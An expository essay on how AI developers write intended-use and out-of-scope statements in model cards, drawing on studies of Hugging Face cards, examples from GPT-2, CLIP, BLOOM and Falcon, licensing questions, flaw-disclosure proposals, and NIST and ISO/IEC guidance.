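Most model cards come from much smaller developers, who publish them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, they found that the top 100 repositories had good cards, but that cards often lacked enough information to fill in sections of the standard template.

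The site has since grown far beyond that sample. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports 2,305,649 models there on 22 December 2025. About a third had no card. Roughly two-thirds (1,519,249) had no task tag, such as "translation", which is about the shortest statement of purpose a developer could give.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded about 1.58 million model card files and compared their vocabulary with that of the templates in NIST's 2025 outline. Of the outline's 305 distinct words, 277 appeared somewhere in the cards. This shows very little, because a word counted even if it appeared only once in all the files.

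Excluding common words such as "the", the two most frequent words in the cards were "information" and "needed", and "optional" came fourth. These three words probably come from Hugging Face's blank template, which marks many entries as optional and has the phrase "More Information Needed" under its headings until someone replaces it. A good part of the 1.58 million files may therefore be forms that nobody filled in. Bajcsy and Keyrouz interpret the word frequencies differently, suggesting that developers emphasise practical details of running a model, whereas NIST emphasises attribution.

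The study also compared headings, but only in small samples. A card passed if at least a quarter of the text of one of its headings matched a heading in NIST's template for models. This very lenient test was passed by 54% of 39 cards for the most downloaded or most liked models and 35% of 92 cards for more typical models.

Models with better documentation tended to have more downloads, but only weakly. In the sample of 92, the rank correlation between a model's downloads and its card's overlap with NIST's vocabulary was 0.33. Among the most popular models, it was −0.04, or practically zero. Good cards may attract users, but developers with many users may also have more staff to write cards.

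These figures don't measure how many developers filled in the intended-use section, because a card can contain the word "use" many times in its instructions for loading the model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* gives direct counts for 48 cards that its researchers sorted into the standard template. All 48 had something under primary intended uses, but 14 named no intended users and 19 had nothing under out-of-scope uses.

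The selection of the 48 cards also favoured better ones. The researchers began with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only English cards of at least 1,000 words, with one card per organisation. Two in five of these developers still left out the exclusions, so the omission is probably more common among model cards in general.

### What a generated statement can be based on

The same researchers tried to make the work easier with two programs built on language models. One rearranges an existing card to fit the template of Mitchell and colleagues, and the other writes a new card from the files that accompany a model.

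Although the rearranging program had instructions to add nothing, it invented or misread material about intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, usually by extending the list to something like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". Only the section on ethical considerations had as many errors. Adding "educators" to a card wrongly suggests that someone considered classrooms, but it looks harmless, so a reviewer could easily let it through.

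The writing program had to cite a file for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't support one. It relied mostly on the model's research paper (if there was one), the configuration file (which holds technical settings), and the tokenizer file (which controls how the model splits up text). With every file available, it left intended users blank in 27% of cards and out-of-scope uses blank in 33%. When the researchers removed the paper from the 26 models that had one, the program left intended users blank in 20 of those 26 cards and out-of-scope uses blank in 19.

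Even without the paper, the program filled in the primary intended uses in all 26 cards. It left that entry blank only when the researchers removed the configuration file instead, in 4 of 46 cards. That ought to worry anyone who plans to generate this field, because a configuration file may show that a model takes and produces text, but not what the developer wanted people to use it for. The program can infer what the model is able to do and enter that as its purpose. For one model, it wrote that the model specialised in a particular language, based on the model's name.

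A panel of language models, one of which had also written the cards, checked the 48 generated cards against the files they cited. It judged 26 entirely correct, meaning that the files supported every statement, and the others typically had one faulty entry. A statement about intended use can pass this check even if nobody tested the model for that use.

A provider can still save time this way if it gives the program the list of uses, the test plan and the results to arrange. If a use has no test, the program should leave the entry blank for a person to deal with.

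### A weak and a better statement

The invented general-purpose assistant, whose provider found that 30% of conversations fell under permitted but unlisted uses, needs an intended-use statement too. The provider's first attempt might be:

> The assistant is a general-purpose AI tool that helps individuals and organisations worldwide with many language tasks. Users should review important outputs.

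This would probably satisfy all three templates. But like "general assistance" in a list of uses, it covers every permitted use. "Worldwide" implies that the assistant works in Bengali and Hausa. "Important" leaves users to decide which answers need checking, and "review" doesn't specify what to look for.

A better version begins by fixing what it describes:

> This statement covers version 4 of the assistant when adults use it through the provider's website and app with the standard filters on. It does not cover the underlying model in other companies' products.

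It then gives each use a row, here with invented results:

| Use | Users | Languages | Required check | Test behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and reports | Adults, at home or at work | English, Spanish, Polish | The writer reads the whole text and confirms every fact. | 200 drafts per language. Editors found invented facts in 3% of English, 4% of Spanish and 9% of Polish drafts. |
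| Summarising a document | Adults who have the original to hand | English, Spanish | The user compares names, dates and amounts with the original. | 200 documents per language, up to 30 pages each. 6% of summaries omitted an essential point. |
| Explaining school mathematics | Teachers, and students over 18 | English | A teacher confirms worked answers before using them in class. | 500 exam questions. 98% of explanations had no errors. |
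| Writing short programs | People who can read the code | English instructions, Python or JavaScript code | The user reads the code and tries it outside live systems first. | 300 tasks. 91% of programs passed tests that the assistant had not seen. |

And it ends:

> People also use the assistant for other permitted tasks. The provider has not tested it for those.

The row on drafting shows why the statement should name languages. Under the weak statement, nobody would have had a reason to test Polish separately, but Polish drafts contained invented facts three times as often as English ones. With 200 drafts, the 95% interval for the Polish rate is about 5% to 13%, so the true rate could be much better or worse than measured, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The provider can improve the assistant's Polish, remove Polish from the row, or publish the figure and let users decide.

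In the row on summaries, the limits of the stated use depend largely on the description of the users. If a user forwards the summary to a colleague who never sees the document, the colleague is outside the stated use, and the essential omissions found in 6% of summaries become more serious.

The column of required checks is the weakest part. An employer can make a manager sign off every report, but the provider of a consumer app can't see whether users compare the dates. It can test whether the check is realistic by giving volunteers summaries with planted errors and counting how many they catch. If most people miss a wrong date, the provider should not rely on the check, however firmly it words the instruction.

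The marketing department may dislike the ending because it contradicts a sales page that promises help with anything. A provider that has signed the EU code would have to resolve this contradiction, because its description of intended uses must follow both its sales material and its technical documentation.

Without the test column, the better statement is about 150 words, which is within the EU form's recommendation, so length doesn't justify using the weak version. The tests take the most work, and the provider has to repeat them when version 5 comes out. Otherwise, the figures will be for a product that people no longer use.

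## Writing the out-of-scope part

The better statement for the invented assistant lists four tested uses and notes that people also use the assistant for other things, but it doesn't yet list uses to avoid. A provider may exclude a use because it hasn't tested the model for it, because the model did badly in tests, because an error would be too serious, or because the use is itself harmful. Each reason needs different support, and readers should respond differently to each.

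### Four reasons for excluding a use

If a provider has tested a model only in English, the model may still work well in Welsh, but this is unknown. The provider can exclude Welsh as untested without any Welsh results, as long as it has an accurate record of what it tested. A customer who wants to use the model in Welsh can run the missing tests.

Poor results are a stronger reason to list a use as out of scope, and the provider should publish them. If customers know that the assistant miscounts the objects in one photograph out of five, they can decide whether that is tolerable for a party game or a stock check. The provider should state which version the figure applies to, because the next version may count better.

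Some errors do too much harm even when they are rare. A model that reads drug doses correctly 99.5% of the time still gets 50 wrong each week in a hospital that gives it 10,000 a week. A provider that excludes a use for this reason has to state the error rate and explain what would happen after an error, including whether anyone would catch it. Having a pharmacist check every dose might do more to make the use acceptable than improving the model would.

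When a use is itself harmful, such as writing malware, good performance increases the harm. The provider therefore justifies the exclusion by describing the harm rather than citing test scores, and usually also forbids the use in its acceptable use policy.

A provider could write "not for medical use" for any of these reasons. If it doesn't say which, a hospital can't tell whether to run a test, wait for the next version, add a check or drop the idea. The hospital can infer only that the provider does not vouch for the use.

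### Four cards and what people did with the models

OpenAI gave a clear reason for excluding some uses of GPT-2, a language model it released in stages during 2019. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* quotes OpenAI as saying it does not support uses that "require the generated text to be true", because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. Most users can tell from this that a poem is in scope and an encyclopedia entry is not. OpenAI also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to the use, which leaves the deployer to do the missing study.

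OpenAI's primary intended users were AI researchers and practitioners, according to a related card on Hugging Face. It also thought writing aids, code completion, games and chat bots were likely uses, according to a user's copy on Hugging Face. One such game, AI Dungeon, a text adventure from December 2019, ran on GPT-2 and did not need its text to be true. Players could not tell whether its developer had met OpenAI's other condition, which was to study the model's biases. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The smallest version still had about 10.1 million downloads in a month in 2026, but a download count doesn't show whether anyone needed the text to be true.

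CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, scores how well a piece of text fits an image. A user can sort photographs by writing labels such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP scores each label against each photograph without further training. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP puts "any deployed use case" out of scope, whether commercial or not.

OpenAI's main reason for excluding every deployment of CLIP was that the model's performance varied with the set of labels, so a test with one set was a poor guide to another. When OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of people and included labels for crimes and animals, it found significant disparities by race and gender, which could shift with the choice of labels. This is a good reason to require a test of each deployment, but a weaker one for excluding even deployments that somebody has tested. Elsewhere in the model card, OpenAI says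 researchers must carefully study the context before deploying such a model, which implies that they may deploy it afterwards.

OpenAI gave other reasons for two narrower exclusions. It limited CLIP to English because it had not purposely trained or evaluated the model in other languages. It also wrote that surveillance and facial recognition are "always" out of scope "regardless of performance", because these uses may be premature while there is a lack of testing norms and checks that the use is fair. That is an argument for waiting, although "always" suggests a permanent exclusion and "regardless of performance" reads like a judgement that these uses are harmful. Better accuracy would not have lifted the exclusion, since CLIP already classified gender correctly for more than 96% of faces in every racial group tested.

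People deployed CLIP despite OpenAI's blanket exclusion of deployment. Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, uses the text half of this same CLIP model to turn a prompt into numbers that guide the image. OpenAI built DALL·E 2, also from 2022, around another CLIP model. Qualcomm has a version for mobile devices, according to Dataloop's *OpenAI Clip*. Roboflow, which sells image-recognition tools, tells customers they can deploy CLIP commercially. The version with OpenAI's exclusion had 6.4 million downloads in one month of 2026.

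OpenAI's tests used lists of labels, so they reveal little about steering an image generator, which involves no such list. The exclusion was accurate in the sense that OpenAI's card contains no test of that use, but it did not help the makers of image generators decide what to test. More than five years after the release, the card still described deployment as "currently" out of scope.

Other developers copied the wording. LAION, a non-profit that trained its own CLIP models, lists guiding image generation as a downstream use in a card on Hugging Face, but then repeats OpenAI's exclusion of all deployment. The copied passage includes the words "our safety assessment", although the assessment was OpenAI's and concerned a different model. Another developer's Hugging Face card contains the same exclusion word for word.

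BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, did better at separating deliberate harm from other exclusions. It listed spam, disinformation and harassment as misuse. Its out-of-scope list covers "high-stakes settings", such as scoring people for jobs or credit, and whole fields, including biomedicine, law and finance. Excluding a whole field is crude because it arguably rules out low-stakes tasks too, such as translating a hospital's canteen menu.

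The list also conflicts with BLOOM's intended uses. BigScience named summarisation and question answering as downstream tasks but excluded "creating reliable summaries" and generating factual content. Presumably, developers may use BLOOM to build a summariser, but no one should rely on its summaries. BigScience explained that BLOOM's output can appear factual but be wrong, yet the card includes no test of factual accuracy. The project had withdrawn most of its results as incorrect, leaving scores for writing Python code and some measurements from training.

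BigScience later trained BLOOM further on tasks including summarisation and question answering, and released the result as BLOOMZ. BLOOM itself now has a modest following, with about 12,000 downloads in a month and 100 linked demonstration apps.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released another large language model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2024) quotes one of its exclusions: "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This doesn't name any use, so a bank and a games studio are both in scope as soon as each considers its own assessment adequate. Amazon offered the model to its cloud customers to deploy that same month, and outsiders couldn't tell which of them had done any assessment. OpenAI's exclusion for GPT-2, written four years earlier, at least told users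 which property of the output to worry about.

### How common exclusions are

Gao and colleagues collected 2,347 model cards and README files from GitHub and Hugging Face. They used keywords to find the ones that discuss ethics, kept one document from each group of near-duplicates, and analysed the 265 relevant ones by hand.

The study counted 87 mentions of out-of-scope uses, not 87 models, and one document can contain several mentions. Of the 265 documents, 71 (26.79%) contain at least one. This percentage is not an estimate for open models in general, because the researchers had already discarded documents that don't discuss ethics.

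About 53% of the mentions exclude critical tasks, and 31% concern deployment, such as a statement that a research model is not for production. The rest include use by certain groups and use without human supervision. Developers exclude critical tasks for two reasons. Some exclude factual writing because they did not train the model for it, while the developer of a personality classifier excludes decisions about jobs and education because so much depends on them. Gao and colleagues counted malicious use separately and found 82 mentions, nearly two-thirds of them about harmful or offensive content.

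Few developers publish the evidence needed to rule out a use because the model performs poorly at it. Among documents that discuss risks in a model's behaviour, such as bias or falsehoods, about 6% include test results and 19% give an example. The other three-quarters only mention the risk.

More recently, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

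The 75.2% figure is probably too high. It seems to come from a keyword search, and the keywords include "capabilities", "availability" and "synthetic". A developer who only advertises a model's coding capabilities would count toward it. The two most common safety topics in the study are information security and weapons risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and "capabilities" is a keyword for both. More popular models did no better, since downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords.

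Chae and colleagues counted a use policy only if the developer referred to it in the card or licence. By that measure, nearly four in five of these models come without a list of forbidden uses. Some of the developers have a policy elsewhere, but it may not be binding there.

### How a permissive licence can cancel a restriction

Permissive open-source licences let people use, change and pass on software with few conditions. They cover 61.4% of the 500 models, and Apache 2.0 alone covers 223 models. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, but it also has a usage policy that restricts high-risk uses, among others. Suppose that a recruitment firm downloads a Qwen model to rank job applicants, and that the policy forbids this. Following the argument of Chae and colleagues, Alibaba would have trouble holding the firm to the policy:

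1. In Section 2 of the licence, Alibaba grants everyone broad rights to copy, modify and distribute the model, with no limit on purpose.
2. Section 4 sets the conditions for passing the model on, such as including the licence and keeping copyright notices. None of them restricts what people do with the model, and Chae and colleagues treat the list as complete.
3. The firm doesn't have to agree to anything. An open-source licence is a one-sided permission, so downloading the model does not by itself create a contract to which Alibaba could attach its policy.
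4. The policy is on a separate website, and Alibaba does not refer to it in the model cards or the licence. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that are merely linked from a page when users had no proper notice of them. Here there isn't even a link.
5. If Alibaba objects, the firm can produce a licence that gives it permission without the restriction.

Chae and colleagues also cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 to show that users need not accept the licence, but that section covers warranties a distributor may choose to offer. Their argument holds without the citation, though it does not show that every use policy fails. Apache 2.0 does not expressly ban use restrictions, and Alibaba could still require customers of its own hosted service to accept the policy. Hiring law also applies to the firm whatever the licence permits.

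A permissive licence cancels an exclusion that is meant to forbid a use, but not one that warns about it. In a forum post, *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, a developer asks how CLIP can have the permissive MIT licence when OpenAI has put all deployment out of scope. Both can be true, because OpenAI permits deployment but has not tested CLIP for the developer's project. An exclusion based on missing tests, poor results or the serious consequences of errors is just as informative under a permissive licence, since permission to use a model is no evidence that it works.

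Developers who want to forbid uses can write the restrictions into the licence. BigScience did this for BLOOM with a Responsible AI License, and its members explain on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site that the restrictions drew on the prohibited uses in the model card. In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues argue for using licences and technical documentation together in this way. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached as an exhibit, and a safety card where the developer states whether the card, policy and licence agree.

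A licence like that would not count as open source under the usual definition, which rules out discrimination against fields of activity. It would also be hard to enforce, because the developer of a downloadable model often can't see what people do with it. The legal basis is uncertain too, because model weights may not qualify for copyright. If they don't, the licence's conditions may not bind people who never agreed to it.

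### Letting the scope decide which flaws count

An exclusion can also affect which complaints a provider has to take seriously. In software security, outsiders who find a vulnerability commonly report it to the vendor and give the vendor time to fix it before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar procedure for AI. Applying it is difficult because models are expected to make some mistakes. One spam message that gets through a filter is not a flaw, but an easy way to get every message through probably is.

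They would use an extended model card to decide what counts. Under *intent*, the provider describes the system's purpose and sets measurable targets. For a malware detector, one target might be to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000. Under *scope*, the provider states the system's limits, including known problems that it can't or won't fix within a year.

A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is within scope and violates the intent. The vendor can also reject the report if the samples are unrepresentative. For example, ten biased answers picked from 10,000 may show very little. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the vendor for data too sensitive to show the reporter.

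This would give providers a good reason to write precise cards, but also a reason to exclude as much as possible. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat adapt the proposal and expect model makers to close reports about excluded uses as invalid. One of their sample scope statements excludes prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model reads. Under a card like CLIP's, a vendor could refuse every report about a deployed product, however many people used it.

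The appeal panel is one safeguard against this. Cattell and colleagues also suggest a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. Once a use passes a threshold, such as a set share of users, the provider has to add it to the card and accept reports about it. This would work reasonably well for a hosted assistant, whose provider can count conversations, but badly for a downloadable model. A rare but dangerous use might also never reach the threshold. In some such cases, the panel could still recommend publicly disclosing a serious out-of-scope problem, but only if it agrees to consider an uncommon use.

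A simpler safeguard would be for the provider to handle each report according to why it excluded the use. It would then almost never close a report just because the use is out of scope. If the provider never tested the use, the report may be the first evidence it has, so refusing the report makes no sense. If the provider has published poor results, it can close a report that repeats them but should read one that shows something worse. If it excluded the use because errors could do serious harm, reports help show how often errors happen and who catches them. And if someone reports that the model helps with a harmful use, the provider has learned that its safeguards failed.

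### Testing two exclusions for the assistant

A usable exclusion makes clear which requests it covers, leaves the advertised uses in scope, and includes a reason. Falcon's exclusion of production use does not make clear which requests it covers, and BLOOM's exclusion of reliable summaries rules out advertised uses. Current cards that leave exclusions to a company-wide policy often can't give a reason specific to a particular model, because the policy does not contain that model's test results.

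The provider of the invented assistant might begin with this:

> The assistant is not suitable for sensitive or high-stakes uses, or where accuracy is important.

A tenant who wants a letter asking for the return of a deposit can't tell whether this exclusion applies, because the sum may be a month's wages to the tenant but trivial to the landlord. The wording also excludes most of the uses the provider advertises. Accuracy is important in a report, a summary and a mathematics lesson, and the provider measured it for all of them. The provider also gives no reason from which a user could work out where the limit lies. Adding examples won't fix these problems, so the provider should delete the exclusion and write separate ones for the uses it has in mind.

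One of those is diagnosis, which the provider already excludes. With invented results, it could write:

> Do not use the assistant to find out what illness someone has, how urgent it is, or whether to change a medicine. We tested version 4 on descriptions of 400 patients whom doctors had judged to need urgent care. It advised 28 of them to wait, and a person who follows that advice could die.

Most users could sort their requests with this wording. It excludes "Is this rash measles?" but not "What does 'benign' mean?" The difficult cases come mid-conversation, when someone asks for a summary of a blood test and then asks whether to worry. The provider can check how clear the wording is by having 20 people sort the same 30 requests and counting how often they agree. If they split evenly on a request, the exclusion needs an example.

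The advertised uses formally remain in scope. A patient may still ask for a summary of a hospital letter, because summarising documents is a listed use. But the provider should check that its 200 test documents included some hospital letters. If they didn't, it has excluded one medical use for good reasons but left another in scope without testing it.

The exclusion also gives two reasons, poor results and a serious error, and supports both. The assistant wrongly advised 7% of the urgent patients to wait, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 9.5%. A clinic can see from this that even a somewhat better version would still need a nurse to check its advice.

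Clear wording won't stop people from asking out-of-scope questions, whatever its legal effect. In the provider's sample, 8% of conversations already fell under excluded uses. If many of those are about symptoms, the provider should train the assistant to direct people to emergency services in urgent cases, and keep testing its answers to out-of-scope questions.

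## Recording the context of use under NIST's framework and the ISO standards

Providers use model cards to tell outsiders what a model is for. They also need an internal record of the system's expected users and setting, the assumptions they have made, and how much risk they accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005, offer guidance on this record. A hospital that deploys a general-purpose model can complete most of the record, but the model's developer has to leave much of it open.

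### The MAP function as a procedure

NIST's framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and has four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities, MAP covers the context of use, MEASURE covers testing, and MANAGE covers the response to risks. MAP has 18 numbered outcomes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that an organisation that has completed them should know enough for a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions and questions for each outcome, and the relevant section here is NIST's *Map*. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so the numbering of the outcomes may change.

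Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters from patients' notes. Five of the outcomes make up its statement of use.

MAP 1.1 covers the system's purpose, its users and their expectations, the settings, the applicable laws and norms, the possible benefits and harms, the assumptions, and the measures for testing. The hospital might write that ward doctors will use the system to draft discharge letters in English for adult patients, and that the doctor who treated the patient will correct and sign each letter. It would list the assumption that doctors have time to compare the draft with the notes. NIST also suggests recording the minimum the system must do to be useful, and asking whether a method without AI would be more trustworthy. For the hospital, that method might be a template that copies the drug list from the prescribing software.

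Under MAP 1.5, the hospital records its risk tolerance, including the level of risk above which it won't deploy the system or will withdraw it. Suppose it sends 10,000 letters a year, 2% of drafts omit a drug, and doctors catch nine in ten omissions. About 20 letters a year would then reach family doctors with a drug missing. If the hospital's maximum is ten such letters a year, it has to improve the drafts or the checking before deploying the system. NIST wants such decisions to be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests.

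The same entry covers "off-label" uses. The term comes from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for something its approval doesn't cover. NIST suggests reviewing these uses, especially in high-risk settings. In a completed record, the hospital states which uses count as off-label and what it decided about them. For instance, doctors might start pasting in notes from the children's ward or asking the system which antibiotic to prescribe. The hospital could test the system on the children's notes and forbid asking it about antibiotics.

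Under MAP 2.1, an organisation states the system's task and the method used, such as a classifier, a recommender or a generative model. The hospital can write "summarising the notes of one admission, using a generative model". Writing only "a generative model" would leave out the task. NIST observes that benefits and risks are easier to map when the task is clear and narrow.

MAP 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. The record should describe settings outside the intended use, the other systems and data the system depends on, its connections to outside networks, and tests of people working with the system in near-real conditions. The hospital might note that the model misreads some local abbreviations and has no access to allergies that a nurse wrote on paper. The hospital should also name the version of the model it tested.

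Finally, under MAP 3.3, the hospital sets the application scope in light of the earlier entries. NIST suggests involving legal and procurement staff and narrowing the scope where necessary, for example by region or by how long the system runs between retrainings. If the system performed poorly in tests for patients with very long stays, the hospital could limit its use to admissions of under two weeks. The purpose recorded under MAP 1.1 would stay the same.

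### When the context is not narrow

In its Playbook, NIST tells organisations to expect people to repurpose and perhaps misuse broadly deployed AI tools "regardless of intentions". A context-of-use record for a general-purpose model is therefore incomplete, by NIST's own account, if it lists only intended purposes.

In the second passage, from a discussion of alternatives to AI, NIST advises organisations to consider whether a context is "narrow enough to manage AI and its potential negative impacts". Discharge letters on a few wards may well be narrow enough. For large language models and open-ended chatbots that deal with the public, NIST warns that the risks may be difficult to map, measure and manage, because both the task and the setting vary. It contrasts these systems with a chatbot that gives templated answers along a fixed path, which is much easier to map.

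NIST also writes, under risk tolerance, that a "no-go" decision "may be considered" if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. Together, these passages give a developer a reason not to release a general-purpose assistant at all, though NIST doesn't go that far. It presents a no-go decision only as an option, and in 2024 it published advice on managing the risks of generative AI, which suggests it doesn't oppose all deployment of such systems.

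A developer could instead narrow the product, as the software firm did with the letting agency's repair assistant, but a company whose customers are paying for generality would lose most of its business. It could also map one use at a time and label the rest as unmapped. This is feasible and more honest than stating a purpose so broad that it covers everything, but it means accepting a risk that nobody has estimated. The developer should say so in its MAP 1.5 entry and name the manager who accepted the risk. Otherwise, the decision to leave those uses unmapped will look like incomplete paperwork.

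The work also continues after release. Under MAP 2.3, NIST suggests checking for capabilities the developer didn't plan, and returning to earlier steps when any appear. It also suggests testing whether the assumptions about deployment settings are still accurate and complete. For a general-purpose model, the developer will probably have to return to MAP 1.1 with every major version as a result of both checks.

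### The generative AI profile and the Berkeley profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, July 2024) adds actions to many of the outcomes. For MAP 1.1, the organisation documents plans for measuring risk. These plans can cover foreseeable misuse and off-label use, past incidents, and the expected ways of combining people and AI. NIST also warns there against relying too heavily on numbers without knowing their limits. For MAP 2.2, the organisation records which upstream data the system relies on and whether other systems depend on it. This is useful for a model built into hundreds of products, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to enter as the purpose of a model that has none.

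Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025) mainly for developers of the largest models. Under MAP 1.1, the minimum steps for anyone who uses the profile include identifying a model's reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, whether or not it has a specific intended purpose.

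In effect, a developer that has no specific use in mind forecasts how people will use the model instead. This is an improvement because the developer can base the forecast on the model's capabilities and on how people used earlier versions. But the forecast will never be complete, and it doesn't show which uses the developer endorses. For example, a developer could list "answering medical questions" as a foreseeable use without saying whether its model is good enough for that.

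For MAP 2.1, Barrett and colleagues suggest using a scheme such as the OECD's classification framework to describe each use, or at least each broad category of use. They note that the OECD's only example for a general-purpose model covers one specific use of GPT-3. The OECD presumably chose a specific use because it was easier to classify than the model.

Their advice on risk tolerance suits a developer better. They recommend thresholds for severe and catastrophic outcomes, with a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as in other kinds of engineering. A developer can set some of these thresholds without knowing the final use, because practical help with a biological weapon is unacceptable in any setting. It can't set one for drugs missing from a discharge letter, because it may know that 2% of drafts omit a drug, but not how many letters the hospital sends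 or how many omissions the doctors catch.

Barrett and colleagues concede that it is very difficult to fully establish the knowledge limits of a general-purpose system. They therefore ask developers to give examples of uses within and beyond those limits, and to put the examples where downstream companies will see them. They offer the least help with application scope (MAP 3.3), where they only tell the developer to consider the uses and misuses it has already identified, and quote nothing on the point from NIST's profile.

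They also propose dividing the work so that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or much more than others in the chain. The developer would test for dangerous capabilities and explain the limits of the training data. The hospital would study its wards, ask the developer for missing information, and report any problems it finds. This seems right, though nobody in the chain is well placed to study a use that neither the developer nor the hospital knows about. The profile also leaves AI agents to a future version, so a developer whose model can send emails or change files will have to add its own entries for tools and permissions.

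### Impact assessment and intended use in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts its text unchanged. Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 supports certification, so an outside auditor can check whether an organisation meets its requirements.

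ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Clause 4.1 requires each organisation to consider the intended purpose of its systems and determine its role. According to a note in the standard, that role can affect which requirements apply and to what extent.

Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing the consequences of AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and account for the technical and social context and the relevant jurisdictions. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out these assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, and to keep the results. If the developer or the hospital adopts the standard, both clauses apply to the systems it has included in its own management system.

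Annex A adds a list of controls, which are measures for managing risk. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. Three parts of the list concern use:

- Under A.5, the organisation assesses effects on individuals and society throughout a system's life, documents the results and keeps them for a defined period. The accompanying guidance suggests recording the intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, predictable failures, relevant demographic groups and the role of humans. This applies to developers, providers and users of AI.
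- Under A.8.2, the organisation gives the system's users the information they need. For the developer, the users include its customers. For the hospital, they are its doctors.
- Under A.9.4, the organisation ensures that the system is used "according to the intended uses" and the accompanying documentation. The control belongs to a group about an organisation's own responsible use of AI, so it mainly binds the hospital. It binds the developer when the developer's own staff use the model.

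The *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis*, a checklist from the certification body ISOQAR, explains that A.9.4 means in practice that the organisation follows the documented instructions, provides human oversight, monitors performance, and keeps logs that can confirm the intended use.

A.9.4 is only as strict as the documents it relies on. If the developer wrote that the model is "a general-purpose tool for language tasks", the hospital could let it draft letters, choose antibiotics or rank job applicants without departing from the intended use. The control would limit the hospital's use of the model only if the hospital wrote a narrower statement for its own system and held its staff to it.

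### Matching the standard to MAP

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that lines up its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It cites the guidance in Annex B, which has the same numbering as the controls in Annex A. For the five outcomes in the hospital's record, the matches are as follows:

| NIST outcome | Clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex A controls |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1: purpose, users, settings, assumptions | 6.1.4 (impact assessment) | A.5.2 to A.5.5 (impact assessment) |
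| MAP 1.5: risk tolerance | 6.1.1 (risks and opportunities) | None |
| MAP 2.1: task and method | None | A.4.2 to A.4.6 (resources), A.6.2.3 (design) |
| MAP 2.2: knowledge limits and oversight | None | A.6.2.7 (technical documentation), A.8.2 (information for users), A.9.3 (objectives for responsible use) |
| MAP 3.3: application scope | 4.3 (scope of the management system) | A.5.2 to A.5.5 (impact assessment) |

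The intended-use control, A.9.4, is missing from this table because NIST matches it to other outcomes, including MAP 1.4, on business value, and MANAGE 1.1, on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead. That makes sense because MAP 1.1 is about writing down a purpose and A.9.4 is about keeping to it, so an organisation could satisfy either without the other.

The match for MAP 3.3 is the weakest. Under clause 4.3, an organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. A developer could write "training and release of language models" there without saying what those models should be used for. The impact assessments would then have to supply the application scope.

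### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but leaves most of its design to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives detailed guidance on the assessment. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, calls the contents of ISO/IEC 42005 requirements, but the standard describes itself as guidance.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) uses more terms for kinds of use than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It defines intended use as use "for which an AI system is designed" and unintended use as the opposite. Restricted use is use that laws, policies or contracts constrain, and sensitive use is use that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies. The categories overlap, which is helpful. Drafting discharge letters is both an intended and a sensitive use for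 the hospital, and the developer's policy may also restrict it.

The definition of intended use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The developer designed the model to handle language in general, so either every language task is intended or no particular one is. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is also hard to apply, because it depends on the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The hospital knows its doctors and can predict that a tired one will sign a letter without reading it. A developer whose intended users are the general public has to predict the behaviour of nearly everyone, including children and people in distress.

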